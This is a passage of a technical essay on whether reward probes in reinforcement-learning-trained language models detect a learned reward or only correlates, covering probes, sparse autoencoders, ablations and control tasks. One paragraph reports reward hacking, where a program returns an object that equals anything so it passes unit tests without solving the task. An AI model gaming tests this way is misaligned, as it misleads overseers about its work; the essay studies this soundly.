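# Do Reward Probes Read a Learned Reward? Checking Probes Against Independently Identified Features

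## Probes, reward training and the problem of correlates

A reward probe is a small model that predicts, from a neural network's internal activity, how much reward the network's output would earn. Researchers fit these probes to language models trained with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces text, a scoring procedure grades it, and an optimiser adjusts the model to make text with high grades more likely. Developers know the grades because they chose the scoring procedure, but they know much less about what the model has learned from them, since different internal computations can produce the same good output. Fitting a probe takes fewer resources than many other ways of studying those computations.

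A probe can predict reward very well from something that merely accompanies it, such as approving words in film reviews or a finished solution in mathematics. Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023) tried one remedy on small models in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*. They looked for the relevant parts of the network with a second method and checked whether the probe relied on the same parts.

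### Activations and linear probes

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token it computes a vector of numbers, the activation. In the transformer, the dominant architecture for language models, each layer adds to what the previous one left. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, write the step as

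$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the activation after layer $\ell$. Attention (Attn) carries information from one token to another. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms each token's vector separately, taking as input $h'_\ell$, the activation that includes the attention output. Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, information from an early layer can survive to the end even if no later layer uses it.

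Much of the research on activations assumes that a property of the text corresponds to a direction in this space, called a feature, and that activations lie further along it when the property is more strongly present. This assumption holds for some properties but not others. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists directions for grammatical number and political leaning, but also notes that some models represent the days of the week in a circle.

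A linear probe looks for one direction that predicts a chosen quantity:

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h + b$$

The vector $w$ holds one weight for each coordinate of the activation $h$, and $b$ is a constant. To train a reward probe, a researcher runs the network over a few thousand texts, saves the activation at some layer and token, and pairs each activation with the reward the text earned. An optimiser then picks the $w$ and $b$ that minimise the prediction error, leaving the network unchanged. If the target is a yes or no, the probe converts $\hat{y}$ into a probability. Finally, the researcher tests the probe on held-out texts, where a probe that has only memorised its training set does badly.

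Probes with hidden layers usually score higher than linear ones. But a flexible enough probe may compute the quantity itself from partial information in the activations, so most researchers prefer linear probes. Even with a linear probe, good held-out accuracy shows only that the quantity can be decoded from the activations, not that the network uses it.

### How a reward enters training

The policy, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, is the model trained to earn reward. It assigns a probability to each completion $y$ given a prompt $x$, and $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters.

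In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of completions, and a separate network, the reward model, learns to score completions so that the preferred one comes out higher. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction, a language model with a small linear layer on its last activation that produces one number, $r(x,y)$. Its loss on a pair is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$, where $y_c$ is the chosen completion, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the gap between the scores into a probability. With scores of 2.0 and 0.5 the reward model gives the human choice a probability of 82%, for a loss of 0.20. The policy then trains to maximise

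$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The classic algorithm for this training is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes completions and the reward model scores them, while another copy of the language model, the value function, predicts the remaining reward at each token. The advantage is the reward obtained minus the reward predicted. PPO makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely, but it stops once a token's probability has moved too far from its value when the policy wrote the text. With a limit of 20%, for example, PPO won't further raise a probability that has already gone from 0.10 to 0.13.

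The reward model has a linear readout of reward by construction, and a value function has something close to one. The policy has neither, and the score affects it only by weighting updates to its parameters. Nothing in the policy's architecture requires it to represent the score.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy can learn straight from the preference pairs. Their method gives each completion an implicit reward,

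$$s(y) = \beta \log \frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

where $p(y)$ is the policy's probability for the completion and $p_0(y)$ the starting model's. If training doubles the probability of a completion and $\beta$ is 0.1, its implicit reward is about 0.07. The loss has the same form as the reward model's, with $s$ in place of $r$: $-\log \sigma(s(y_c) - s(y_r))$. It falls as the chosen completion gains on the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that two rewards which differ only by an amount that depends on the prompt produce the same preferences and the same optimal policy, and this applies to the PPO objective above as well. It has an awkward consequence for probes. In theory the finished policy bears no trace of how rewards compare between one prompt and another, so a probe that does well mainly by telling easy prompts from hard ones may owe little to the training. Comparing completions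 of the same prompt is safer.

Some tasks need no human preferences, because a program can check the answer. The simplest such reward, written $\mathbf{1}[y \equiv y^*]$ in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026), is 1 if the answer matches the reference $y^*$ and 0 otherwise. In Lambert's example, a script extracts the final answer to a question about the sum of all primes below 20 and compares it with 77. For code, the checker is a set of unit tests, and some developers give partial credit for the fraction that pass. A common algorithm here, group relative policy optimisation, has the policy answer each question several times. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is right, it gets an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones get about −0.6. If all four are right, or all wrong,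 the policy learns nothing from that question. Reward and correctness are the same thing in this setting, but a probe is no easier to interpret, because it may be detecting a correct answer or only text that looks like the end of a solution.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Finding features without a probe is hard because a neuron, meaning one coordinate of an activation, often responds to several unrelated concepts. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than its activations have dimensions by placing them along directions that are nearly at right angles. Barez and colleagues caution that such neurons can also arise without superposition.

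A two-dimensional example shows how superposition could work. Three features have directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength 1, the activation measures 1 along its direction and −0.5 along each of the other two, so ignoring negative values recovers the right feature. If the first two are both active with strength 1, they partly cancel and each measures only 0.5. The arrangement saves a dimension and works well as long as few features are active at a time.

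The sparse autoencoder (SAE) exploits this. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild activations from a few active features out of a large dictionary:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E h + b_E), \qquad \hat{h} = W_D z$$

$$L = \|h - \hat{h}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

The encoder matrix $W_E$ and the constants $b_E$ turn an activation $h$ into a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and ReLU replaces every negative strength with zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_D$ is one dictionary entry, a direction in the original activation space. The rebuilt activation $\hat{h}$ is the sum of these columns, each multiplied by its feature strength.

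The first term of the loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction. The second is the sum of the strengths, which drives most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between accuracy and the number of active features. Penalizing that number would be more direct, but it does not change when a strength changes slightly, so gradient descent could not reduce it. Designers usually also fix the length of each dictionary column at one. Otherwise, the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking every strength and lengthening every column to match, without making fewer features active.

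SAEs are useful as a second method because this training uses no reward labels, although researchers dispute how closely the dictionary entries match anything the network itself uses. A dictionary may hold many thousands of unnamed entries, too many for people to inspect by hand, so researchers use a language model to describe them. In a procedure from Bills and colleagues, summarised by Marks and colleagues, GPT-4 receives a passage with one neuron's activation at each token, rescaled from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. GPT-4 then predicts the activation at each token as if the description were true, and the description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. The same procedure works for SAE features, and researchers can then prompt the model to judge whether a described feature is relevant to the training task. If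 a policy earns reward for positive sentiment, for example, a feature for approving phrases would count as relevant, but one for the characters of a foreign script would not.

A description is still only a label. To see whether a feature affects the output, researchers ablate it: they set its strength to zero, or remove its direction $w$ from the activation, and let the network carry on from there. The removal is a projection,

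$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\|w\|^2}\, w$$

after which the activation has no component along $w$. If the policy now writes text that earns less reward, the feature was probably contributing, though a clumsy removal can damage other features too. An unchanged reward is weaker evidence, since other directions may carry the same information.

### A probe on film reviews

Suppose a developer trains a policy to write film reviews, with a reward of 1 if the review recommends the film and 0 otherwise. A researcher collects reviews, saves the policy's activations and fits a linear probe to predict the reward from them. For simplicity, suppose the activation consists of three features, each either on or off. The first responds to positive words, and the second responds to the topic, here whether the film is a comedy. The third is the learned reward, a quantity that arose in training and tracks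 this reward. The collected reviews happen to praise comedies and pan horror films.

| Review | Positive words | Comedy | Learned reward | Actual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A great comedy, go and see it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Lovely comedy with a wonderful cast | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A dull horror film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Skip this awful horror film | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The probe has three weights and a constant. It fits all four reviews perfectly whenever the constant is 0 and the weights add up to 1. Weights of (1, 0, 0) therefore give a perfect probe that reads only positive words, (0, 1, 0) one that reads only the topic, and (0, 0, 1) one that reads the learned reward. Many optimisers also keep the weights small, which makes each weight one third and gives a probe that reads all three features. Held-out reviews from the same collection can't distinguish these probes, because those reviews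 follow the same pattern.

Unusual reviews would separate the candidates. "This comedy is not great" activates the first two features but receives a reward of 0. "I have seen this horror film four times and will go again" activates only the third and receives a reward of 1. The word probe and the topic probe get both reviews wrong, and so does the even mixture, which predicts 2/3 for the first and 1/3 for the second. But if only two reviews in a hundred are like these, the word probe still scores 98%, which would alarm few researchers. Adding more unusual reviews helps rule out only the correlates that somebody has thought of.

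A reward probe could plausibly be detecting positive wording rather than a learned reward. Lee and colleagues note that GPT-2 small and two Pythia models represent film-review sentiment as a linear direction, though none of them was trained to earn reward for positive reviews. A probe on the developer's policy could therefore find a direction that existed before reward training began.

Researchers can check whether a probe reads a learned reward by identifying the reward-relevant features without using the probe, then seeing whether the probe relies on the same features. For instance, they can have a language model describe the features in an SAE's dictionary, then ablate those that seem to matter. If the probe picks out these features much more often than comparison features, this supports the claim that it reads a learned reward. If it does not, its accuracy needs another explanation.

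## What counts as a representation of learned reward

The film-review example assumed that the policy contained a learned reward. In a real network, a researcher has to decide what would count as one, which is harder because researchers use "reward" for at least five different quantities. A probe may predict one of them well and another badly.

### Five quantities called reward

One is a property of the text that happens to earn reward. For one of their tasks, Marks and colleagues rewarded positive words in film reviews. They took the ratings from VADER, a lexicon whose annotators scored words from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive), and set the reward for a text $s$ to

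$$R(s) = \mathrm{clip}\Big(\tfrac{1}{5}\sum_{w \in s} V(w),\ -10,\ 10\Big)$$

where $V(w)$ is the rating of the word $w$ and the clip keeps the result between −10 and 10. A text whose only rated words are "great" (3.1) and "loved" (2.9) earns 1.2. Nobody needs to look inside a network to work this out.

A reward model's score stands in for preferences that nobody can write down. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) calls this stand-in the proxy reward and the intended objective the ground-truth reward, and it also counts many automatic checks of mathematics and code as proxies. If a reward model favours long answers but people prefer short ones, a probe that predicts the score and a probe that predicts the human choice have different targets, though a paper might call both reward probes.

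Marks and colleagues introduced a broader notion, the learned feedback pattern. Let $H(X,\theta_0)$ be the activations on input $X$ before reward training and $H(X,\theta)$ the activations afterwards. The learned feedback pattern is whatever part of the difference

$$H(X,\theta) - H(X,\theta_0)$$

training caused and makes the outputs do better under the training loss. An internal estimate of reward would qualify, but so would a new tendency to open every review with praise, which raises the reward without estimating it. The definition also compares two networks, so a probe on the finished policy can't establish by itself that it has found such a pattern.

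Value is the expected reward from an unfinished text. For tasks with a right answer, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, write it as

$$V^{M}(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_{M}\left[r(s_T) \mid s_t\right]$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything written up to step $t$, and $r(s_T)$ is 1 if the finished answer is correct and 0 if not. The superscript $M$ shows that the value depends on the policy. The same half-written proof has a higher value for a strong policy than for a weak one, because the strong policy is more likely to finish it correctly. A researcher can estimate the value by having the policy complete the text many times and calculating the fraction of completions that are correct. For example, if eight out of ten are correct, the estimate is 0.8.

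The temporal-difference error is the change in value from one step to the next:

$$\delta_t = \gamma V(s_t) - V(s_{t-1}), \qquad \delta_{\text{end}} = r(s_T) - V(s_T)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and a solution's value starts at 0.5, rises to 0.8 after a good step, and drops to 0.3 after an algebra mistake. If the final answer is wrong, the errors are +0.3, −0.5 and −0.3. They add up to −0.5, the difference between the actual reward of 0 and the initial expectation of 0.5. A probe for value and a probe for the error therefore predict quite different quantities. Before the answer begins, value varies only with the question, so a probe that detects hard questions can predict it well. But detecting hard questions is little help in predicting which step of a solution will go wrong.

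Finally, a policy might predict what the evaluator will accept rather than what is correct. For example, a Python program can return an object that counts as equal to anything, so it passes unit tests that compare its output with the right answer even though it has solved nothing. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, treat such a program as a hack if it passes at least 80% of an incomplete set of tests (the proxy reward) but scores below 10% on the complete set (the gold reward). An accurate prediction of the evaluator's score would be high for this program, while an accurate judgement of correctness would be low. In their experiments, the two diverged as training went on. Both differ from value, which concerns the policy's own future completions. A policy could judge a finished program that somebody else wrote without being able to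 predict how its own next attempt will turn out.

### Four conditions

Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually ask for more. Shea, for example, explains representation through internal states that stand in an exploitable relation to the world, such as correlation, and take part in processes that serve some task. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, carried this stricter sense over to language models. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set out what an internal state must do to count as a belief, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, did the same for an internal model of the world. None of them wrote about reward, but their criteria suggest four conditions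 for a learned-reward representation:

1. Information: the activations carry information about the reward.
2. Origin: reward training put the quantity there or reshaped it.
3. Tracking: the quantity follows the reward when the reward and its correlates part.
4. Use: the network uses the quantity to produce its output.

Information is the condition that ordinary probing tests. Harding measures it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing the activation $h$ reduces uncertainty about the property $Z$:

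$$I(Z;h) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid h)$$

If half the texts earn the reward, the initial uncertainty about the reward, $H(Z)$, is one bit. A probe's expected cross-entropy loss cannot be lower than $H(Z \mid h)$, the uncertainty that remains given the activations. So a probe with an expected loss of 0.3 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.7 bits about the reward. A high loss doesn't show that the activations lack this information, since a different probe might do better.

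For origin, the nearest criterion comes from Li and colleagues, who call a world model "learned" only if no equally simple function of the raw input would produce it. This rules out information that can be read directly from the data, but it is too lenient for reward, because a language model learns to compute many things in pre-training that no simple function of the text could supply. The probe therefore has to be compared with the same kind of probe on the starting model, using the same layer and texts. Marks and colleagues instead compared their sentiment probes with a probe that had random weights, which doesn't test origin. There is some evidence that training can change a network in the required way. *Representation learning in the artificial and biological neural networks underlying sensorimotor integration* reports that neurons representing value became more common as four reinforcement-learning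 agents learned their task.

Tracking addresses the problem with the comedy and horror reviews. Herrmann and Levinstein describe a similar problem for belief. To find a model's representation of truth, a researcher has to use sentences about settled facts, and in those sentences truth coincides with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. In earlier work, they had tested probes that classified simple statements as true or false with over 80% accuracy. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts dropped to between 40% and 60%. They therefore also require coherence, which means the reading should stay the same when the wording changes, and uniformity, which means the same decoding should work across subjects. A reward probe should likewise give the same reading for two phrasings that earn the same reward.

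Tracking can't require perfect agreement, though, because a policy may learn its reward imperfectly. "Precious" scores 2.7 in VADER, but one of Marks and colleagues' probes gave it −0.81. Either the policy or the probe had the word wrong. Harding's test for telling which is to change the activation so that plausible decoders read the true label from it, leave other information alone, and see whether the output improves. If it does, the network had misrepresented the word. If the output doesn't change, the network may not have been using this information, in which case the error shows only that the probe was wrong.

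Harding tests whether a model uses a property by running a similar experiment in reverse. The ablation must reduce the information about the property for every plausible decoder, since the model may not decode it the way the researcher's probe does, and it must leave other properties intact. If the model uses the property, its output should then get worse in an expected way. Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with 99% probability on "is" and 1% on "are". If ablating grammatical number changes these to 50% each, the model was using number. If the model instead puts 99% on "was" and 1% on "were", the ablation has damaged something else.

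The expected damage is harder to specify for reward. A policy that has lost its estimate of reward ought to earn less, but so will a policy that can no longer write grammatically. Herrmann and Levinstein meet the same difficulty with belief, because true beliefs help both honest speakers and deceivers. It also matters whether the network uses the quantity to learn or to choose actions. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) draws this distinction for rats. Similarly, the predictions of PPO's value function shape the updates during training, but the policy can write text without them.

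Researchers disagree about whether a network must use information for it to count as a representation. Li and colleagues allow that a network can contain a world model that has no effect on its output, and they treat being "causal" as a further property. Harding requires use for representation, and Herrmann and Levinstein require it for belief. Most reward probes show that a network carries information about reward without establishing whether the network uses it, so whether they have found a representation depends on the definition. Herrmann and Levinstein also treat their requirements as matters of degree and as partly practical, since researchers could not usefully treat a state as a belief if they could not measure or interpret it, whatever it did inside the network.

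Another dispute is whether a representation must be relative to a particular task and capable in principle of being wrong. Harding's criteria require both. *Representation in large language models* (2025) rejects both requirements, arguing that tying representation to a task makes the concept less general and that misrepresentation explains nothing on its own. Herrmann and Levinstein consider the second requirement redundant for belief, since anything that marks sentences as true or false can mark one wrongly. For reward, Harding's criteria seem the better choice. A learned reward is already tied to one training task, so little generality is lost, and researchers need a way to tell a mistaken estimate from no estimate.

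### Sentiment that was there before training

Li and colleagues discuss a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One of its neurons predicted a review's sentiment as accurately as the best methods of the time. The network wrote positive text when Radford's team held the neuron at one and negative text when they held it at zero. The network therefore used the neuron's information about sentiment, even though its training involved no reward.

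If a developer now trained this network to write positive reviews and a reward probe found the same neuron, the probe would fail on origin unless training had changed the neuron or how the network uses it. If training strengthened the neuron's effect on the next word without changing its activity, probes would score the same before and after, and only a comparison of ablations before and after would reveal the change. Even then, "the policy now relies more on sentiment" would describe the result better than "the policy represents its reward".

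The VADER reward offers a sharper test because it adds up word scores and ignores grammar, so "great" adds 0.62 to the reward even in "not great". Adding "not" should lower the activation of a feature that tracks sentiment, but not of one that tracks this reward. If a feature's activation fell on "not great" before training and rises on it afterwards, training has shifted the feature from sentiment towards the reward.

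### High reward by habit

A policy might also earn its reward without estimating it. Suppose the film-review policy learns to end every review with a recommendation and gets a reward of 1 every time. The reward never varies across the policy's own reviews, so $H(Z)$ is zero and a probe has nothing to predict. The probe may still look accurate on other people's reviews by detecting sentiment.

Nothing in the training procedure forbids this, since the reward only weights the updates. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes the same procedure running on random rewards, where there is nothing about the response to estimate. Xu and colleagues give a reason to expect an estimate all the same. In an idealised setting, the best policy satisfies

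$$\tau \log \pi^*(a \mid s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

where $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value after choosing token $a$, $V^*(s)$ is the value before the choice, and the temperature $\tau$ sets how much randomness the policy keeps. A good policy's probabilities therefore contain information about value. But they contain only a difference. Add 5 to both terms and the policy stays the same, so it could choose every token perfectly and hold no record of whether its prospects were good or bad. Xu and colleagues offer the argument as motivation and not as proof, and it cannot carry much more weight than that.

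Neuroscientists have already run into this confusion. Many studies reported that neurons in the striatum, a region deep in the brain, represent action-values, the rewards an animal expects from each available action. In *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018) showed that neurons encoding only the probability of a choice can pass the usual tests for action-value, even when the learning rule never computes one. They also simulated 20,000 neurons whose activity drifted at random, unrelated to the task. The standard analysis classified 42% of them as action-value neurons, because slow drift in the activity lined up by chance with slow changes in the values. When they applied a safer method to real recordings, they detected no action-values. A language-model probe could likewise pick up choice probability instead of reward, since the policy may be more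 likely to write "go and see it" on the same texts where the reward is higher.

Behaviour does not establish whether a policy represents learned reward. Eder and Dignath (2019), in *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*, describe the hallmark of a habit as insensitivity to changes in what its outcome is worth. A researcher could run a similar test by stating in the prompt that the evaluator now prefers negative reviews. But a policy that kept praising films might have no estimate of reward, or only an outdated one. Psychologists are similarly divided over whether habits involve stored values, and *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes an account on which habits consist of stored action-values.

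*When Does Reward Teach State?* (Allchin, 2026) studies how often small recurrent networks earn reward without the relevant internal state. An agent and a random process emit symbols in random order, and each symbol can change the state of a hidden machine. The agent receives a reward of 1 if the machine ends in an accepting state, which in one task means ending with an even number of 1s. The experimenter knows the machine, so a probe can test at each step whether the agent has kept track of its state. In a hard class of machines, 86 of 103 failed the probe, but mostly the agents earned little reward as well. High reward without the state was rare. An agent can also have a readable state and still earn little reward. The probe looked for the state of the task, not for a reward estimate. The result makes pure habit less plausible where success depends on tracking what has happened so far,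 but it provides little evidence about tasks where one stock phrase earns full reward.

### Reward models

A reward model must contain some reward quantity, because its output is one. A linear probe with the same weights as the readout predicts the score perfectly. Training installed the readout, and the output depends on it. The score therefore meets all four conditions, but we learn nothing new about the model by confirming this.

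Li and colleagues are most interested in world models that are "emergent", meaning that no simple function of the output would give them. They point out that finding sentiment halfway through a network is no surprise if the network's task is to measure sentiment. A reward model automatically tracks its own score, so the interesting questions are what the score is made of in earlier layers and whether it follows human preferences where length or politeness would skew it.

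A policy trained with DPO is an intermediate case. Its implicit reward is a simple function of the ratio between the policy's output probabilities and the starting model's, and the policy's output gives only the first of these. Finding the whole ratio represented inside the policy would therefore be more informative than finding a score inside a reward model, but less surprising than finding a score inside a policy whose probabilities had no such relation to the reward.

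### The case for a weaker standard

Many people who use probes don't need to know whether the network uses the information a probe finds. A developer who wants to flag answers that will probably fail needs a good prediction, and can ignore where it comes from. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes philosophical theories on which representing something means carrying information about it, as smoke carries information about fire. On these theories, a successful probe is already evidence of representation, and whether the network uses the information is a separate question.

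The stricter conditions also cannot be met in full, because no experiment can check every plausible decoder or confirm that an ablation has spared every other property. Harding treats the tests as an ideal that real experiments approach. How close an experiment must come depends on what the researcher wants to explain. If researchers set the threshold too high, they will discard probes that work.

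This is a good argument for using the probe to monitor texts like those in the test set, but it is much weaker once somebody acts on the readings. Suppose the developer has the policy write a hundred reviews and keeps the one with the highest reading, using a probe that responds only to positive words. That review could easily be "not great, not lovely, not wonderful". Searching for high readings tends to find texts on which the probe's reading doesn't match the reward, even if such texts were rare in the test set.

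Prediction is also too weak a standard for claims about what a policy has learned. A developer may want to know whether training on human ratings taught a policy to estimate how helpful an answer is or how much the rater will like it. When the two coincide, a probe's accuracy doesn't show which one the policy learned to estimate.

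## How an accurate probe can read the wrong thing

The film-review probe that read only positive words was accurate because of the reviews in its test set. A probe can also be accurate because it learned the task on its own, or because the activations contain so much information that a linear probe can decode almost anything from them. Sometimes the labels record something other than reward, such as which model wrote the text. Passing a control for one of these problems doesn't rule out the others.

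### Probes that learn the task themselves

In the 2010s, many researchers used probes to study grammar. They trained a probe to predict each word's part of speech from a network's activations, and took high accuracy as evidence that the network represented parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, warned that the probe might instead recognise each word and memorise its usual tag. To measure how much a probe could memorise, they invented a control task. They gave every word in the vocabulary a random choice of the 45 tags and used that tag wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might be a preposition in every sentence. No network has any reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

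$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real task}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control task}}$$

On ELMo, a language model that predates most transformers, a linear probe labelled 97.2% of words correctly in the real task and 71.2% in the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have got most of its score by memorising. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised its selectivity to 16.6 and lowered its real-task accuracy by 0.1 points.

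The flexible probe also made different mistakes, such as often labelling "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names like "Environmental Systems Co.", where the correct tag is singular. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the probe detected plurals and names separately and combined them. A flexible reward probe could similarly combine, say, a confident tone and a finished answer into a score that exists only in the probe.

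Rewards need a different control task because a reward usually belongs to a whole text, not a word. The researcher has to work out what a probe could exploit in the dataset. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) did this for one probe in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They took the activation at one token of a model's written reasoning, inserted it into a run where the same model had to answer immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. The probe predicts this outcome from the activation. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by estimating the token's position.

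They therefore built two controls. One gives all activations at the same position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among the activations at each position, which preserves the position's success rate but breaks any other link between activations and labels. They scored the probes by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing scores 0.5. On Llama 3.1 8B, the real probes averaged 0.836 over 25 tasks and the controls averaged 0.615 and 0.552, so position explains some, but not most, of the probes' success.

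*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks look nothing like language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but in a control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. A probe that is bad at memorising could still be good at learning grammar on its own, and selectivity would not reveal this. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes a different measure, the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. This includes the bits needed to describe the probe, so a probe that needs elaborate weights to reach its accuracy gets a worse score.

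For reward, the bigger limitation is that selectivity can't show whether a probe reads reward or only a correlate of it. Barez and colleagues therefore go too far in taking high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. In the film-review example, the activation has only three features, so no probe could memorise a random reward for each review, and every probe would score about 50% on such a control. The probe that reads only positive words scores 98% on the real rewards, so it has an excellent selectivity of about 48 points despite reading the wrong thing.

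### Rich activations

A linear probe that has memorised nothing can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with what the network learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue this using random features. Suppose a network applies many fixed, random functions to its input, such as waves with random frequencies. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of these functions, and a weighted sum of enough waves can approximate any smooth curve. With enough random features, the probe can therefore predict any sufficiently smooth property of the input to any desired accuracy, even though the network is untrained.

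Within its limits, the VADER reward is a sum of word scores. A linear probe can therefore recover it from any activation that encodes the word counts linearly, even if the network was never trained on a reward.

Hewitt and Liang ran an untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the network processes their context. A linear probe on this network labelled 96.3% of words correctly, compared with 97.2% and 96.6% on the two trained layers. Selectivity, however, was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for the second trained layer, which suggests that the probe on the trained layer depended less on recognising individual words.

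Kutluozen and colleagues want to distinguish a network whose activations mostly vary with the quantities of interest from one where those quantities are a small part of a much larger mixture. They propose three diagnostics. Reverse predictivity turns the probe around and predicts the activations from the quantities:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - W z(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E} f\|^2}$$

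Here $f(x)$ is the activation, $z(x)$ holds the quantities, and $W$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. The result is the share of the activations' variance that the quantities explain. Spectral concentration measures whether the directions in which the activations vary most are linear functions of the quantities. The last diagnostic is transfer, which means training the probe under one condition and testing it under another.

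They tested these on a simulation with two hidden numbers between −1 and 1. A fixed set of 256 random waves encoded the numbers, and a small network processed the waves. With 1,024 hidden units, the forward probe was nearly perfect even on an untrained network, but the reverse $R^2$ was only about 0.2. After they trained the network to output the two numbers, the forward $R^2$ was 1.000 and the reverse $R^2$ was 0.78. Adding a penalty on large weights raised the reverse $R^2$ to 0.99 and left the forward $R^2$ at 1.000, so an ordinary probe's results would barely differ across the three networks.

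Their tests on real networks all use vision models. In one test, DINOv3 processed drawn scenes of people and animals. Linear probes recovered the figures' positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, but the positions explained only 18% of the variance in the activations. For an untrained copy, the numbers were 0.33 and 2%, although better tuning of the probe raised its $R^2$ to 0.66. So at realistic sizes, random features are not yet enough for a probe to match its accuracy on the trained network, and comparing it with a probe on an untrained network is informative.

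Reverse predictivity is less suitable for reward. If an activation has 100 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and one of them is exactly the reward, the reverse $R^2$ is only 0.01. Kutluozen and colleagues correct for this by dividing by a ceiling, the largest share of variance that any single direction could explain, which here is also 0.01. But if one unrelated coordinate has ten times the variance of the others, the ceiling rises to 0.09 and the reward reaches only a tenth of it, even though the network encodes the reward exactly as before. They acknowledge that their variance-based measures undervalue sparse or low-variance directions, and that transfer tests and sparse autoencoders detect these better. A learned reward would probably be sparse or low-variance, because a language model has to represent a great deal besides reward.

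### Weights that cancel noise

Even if the activations contain the reward, the probe's weights can point to the wrong features. Suppose one coordinate equals the reward plus some noise, and another equals the noise alone. Weights of 1 and −1 then predict the reward perfectly, even though half the probe's weight is on a coordinate that carries no information about reward by itself.

Mehrafarin and Konstas compared each probe's weight vector with the direction along which successful and failed activations differ. The typical cosine between them was about 0.30 for Llama and 0.23 for Qwen 2.5 7B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The weights also changed more with the choice of training questions than the difference between the classes did. When they trained each probe five times on overlapping sets of questions and took the least similar pair, the median cosine for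 Llama was 0.82 for the weights and 0.99 for the class difference. Large weights alone are therefore a poor guide to which features a reward probe relies on. The difference in average activation between high-reward and low-reward texts is a useful second measure, though it will also reflect anything that correlates with the labels.

### Solution completeness

Correct solutions to mathematics problems tend to look different from incorrect ones, even when a program checks the answers. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) set out to find features of good reasoning but ended up measuring this difference.

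They started with a public collection of solutions from group relative policy optimisation, each with a reward between −1 and 3. After filtering out very short, repetitive and non-English texts, they kept 1,000 solutions with rewards of at least 2.0 and 1,000 with rewards of at most 0.5. They then ran Llama-3.1-8B on these solutions and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on its activations. The reward determined which solutions were used to train the SAE, but did not appear in its loss.

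To measure how well the features separated the two groups, they used the silhouette score. For each solution, let $a$ be its average distance to its own group and $b$ its average distance to the other group. The score is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

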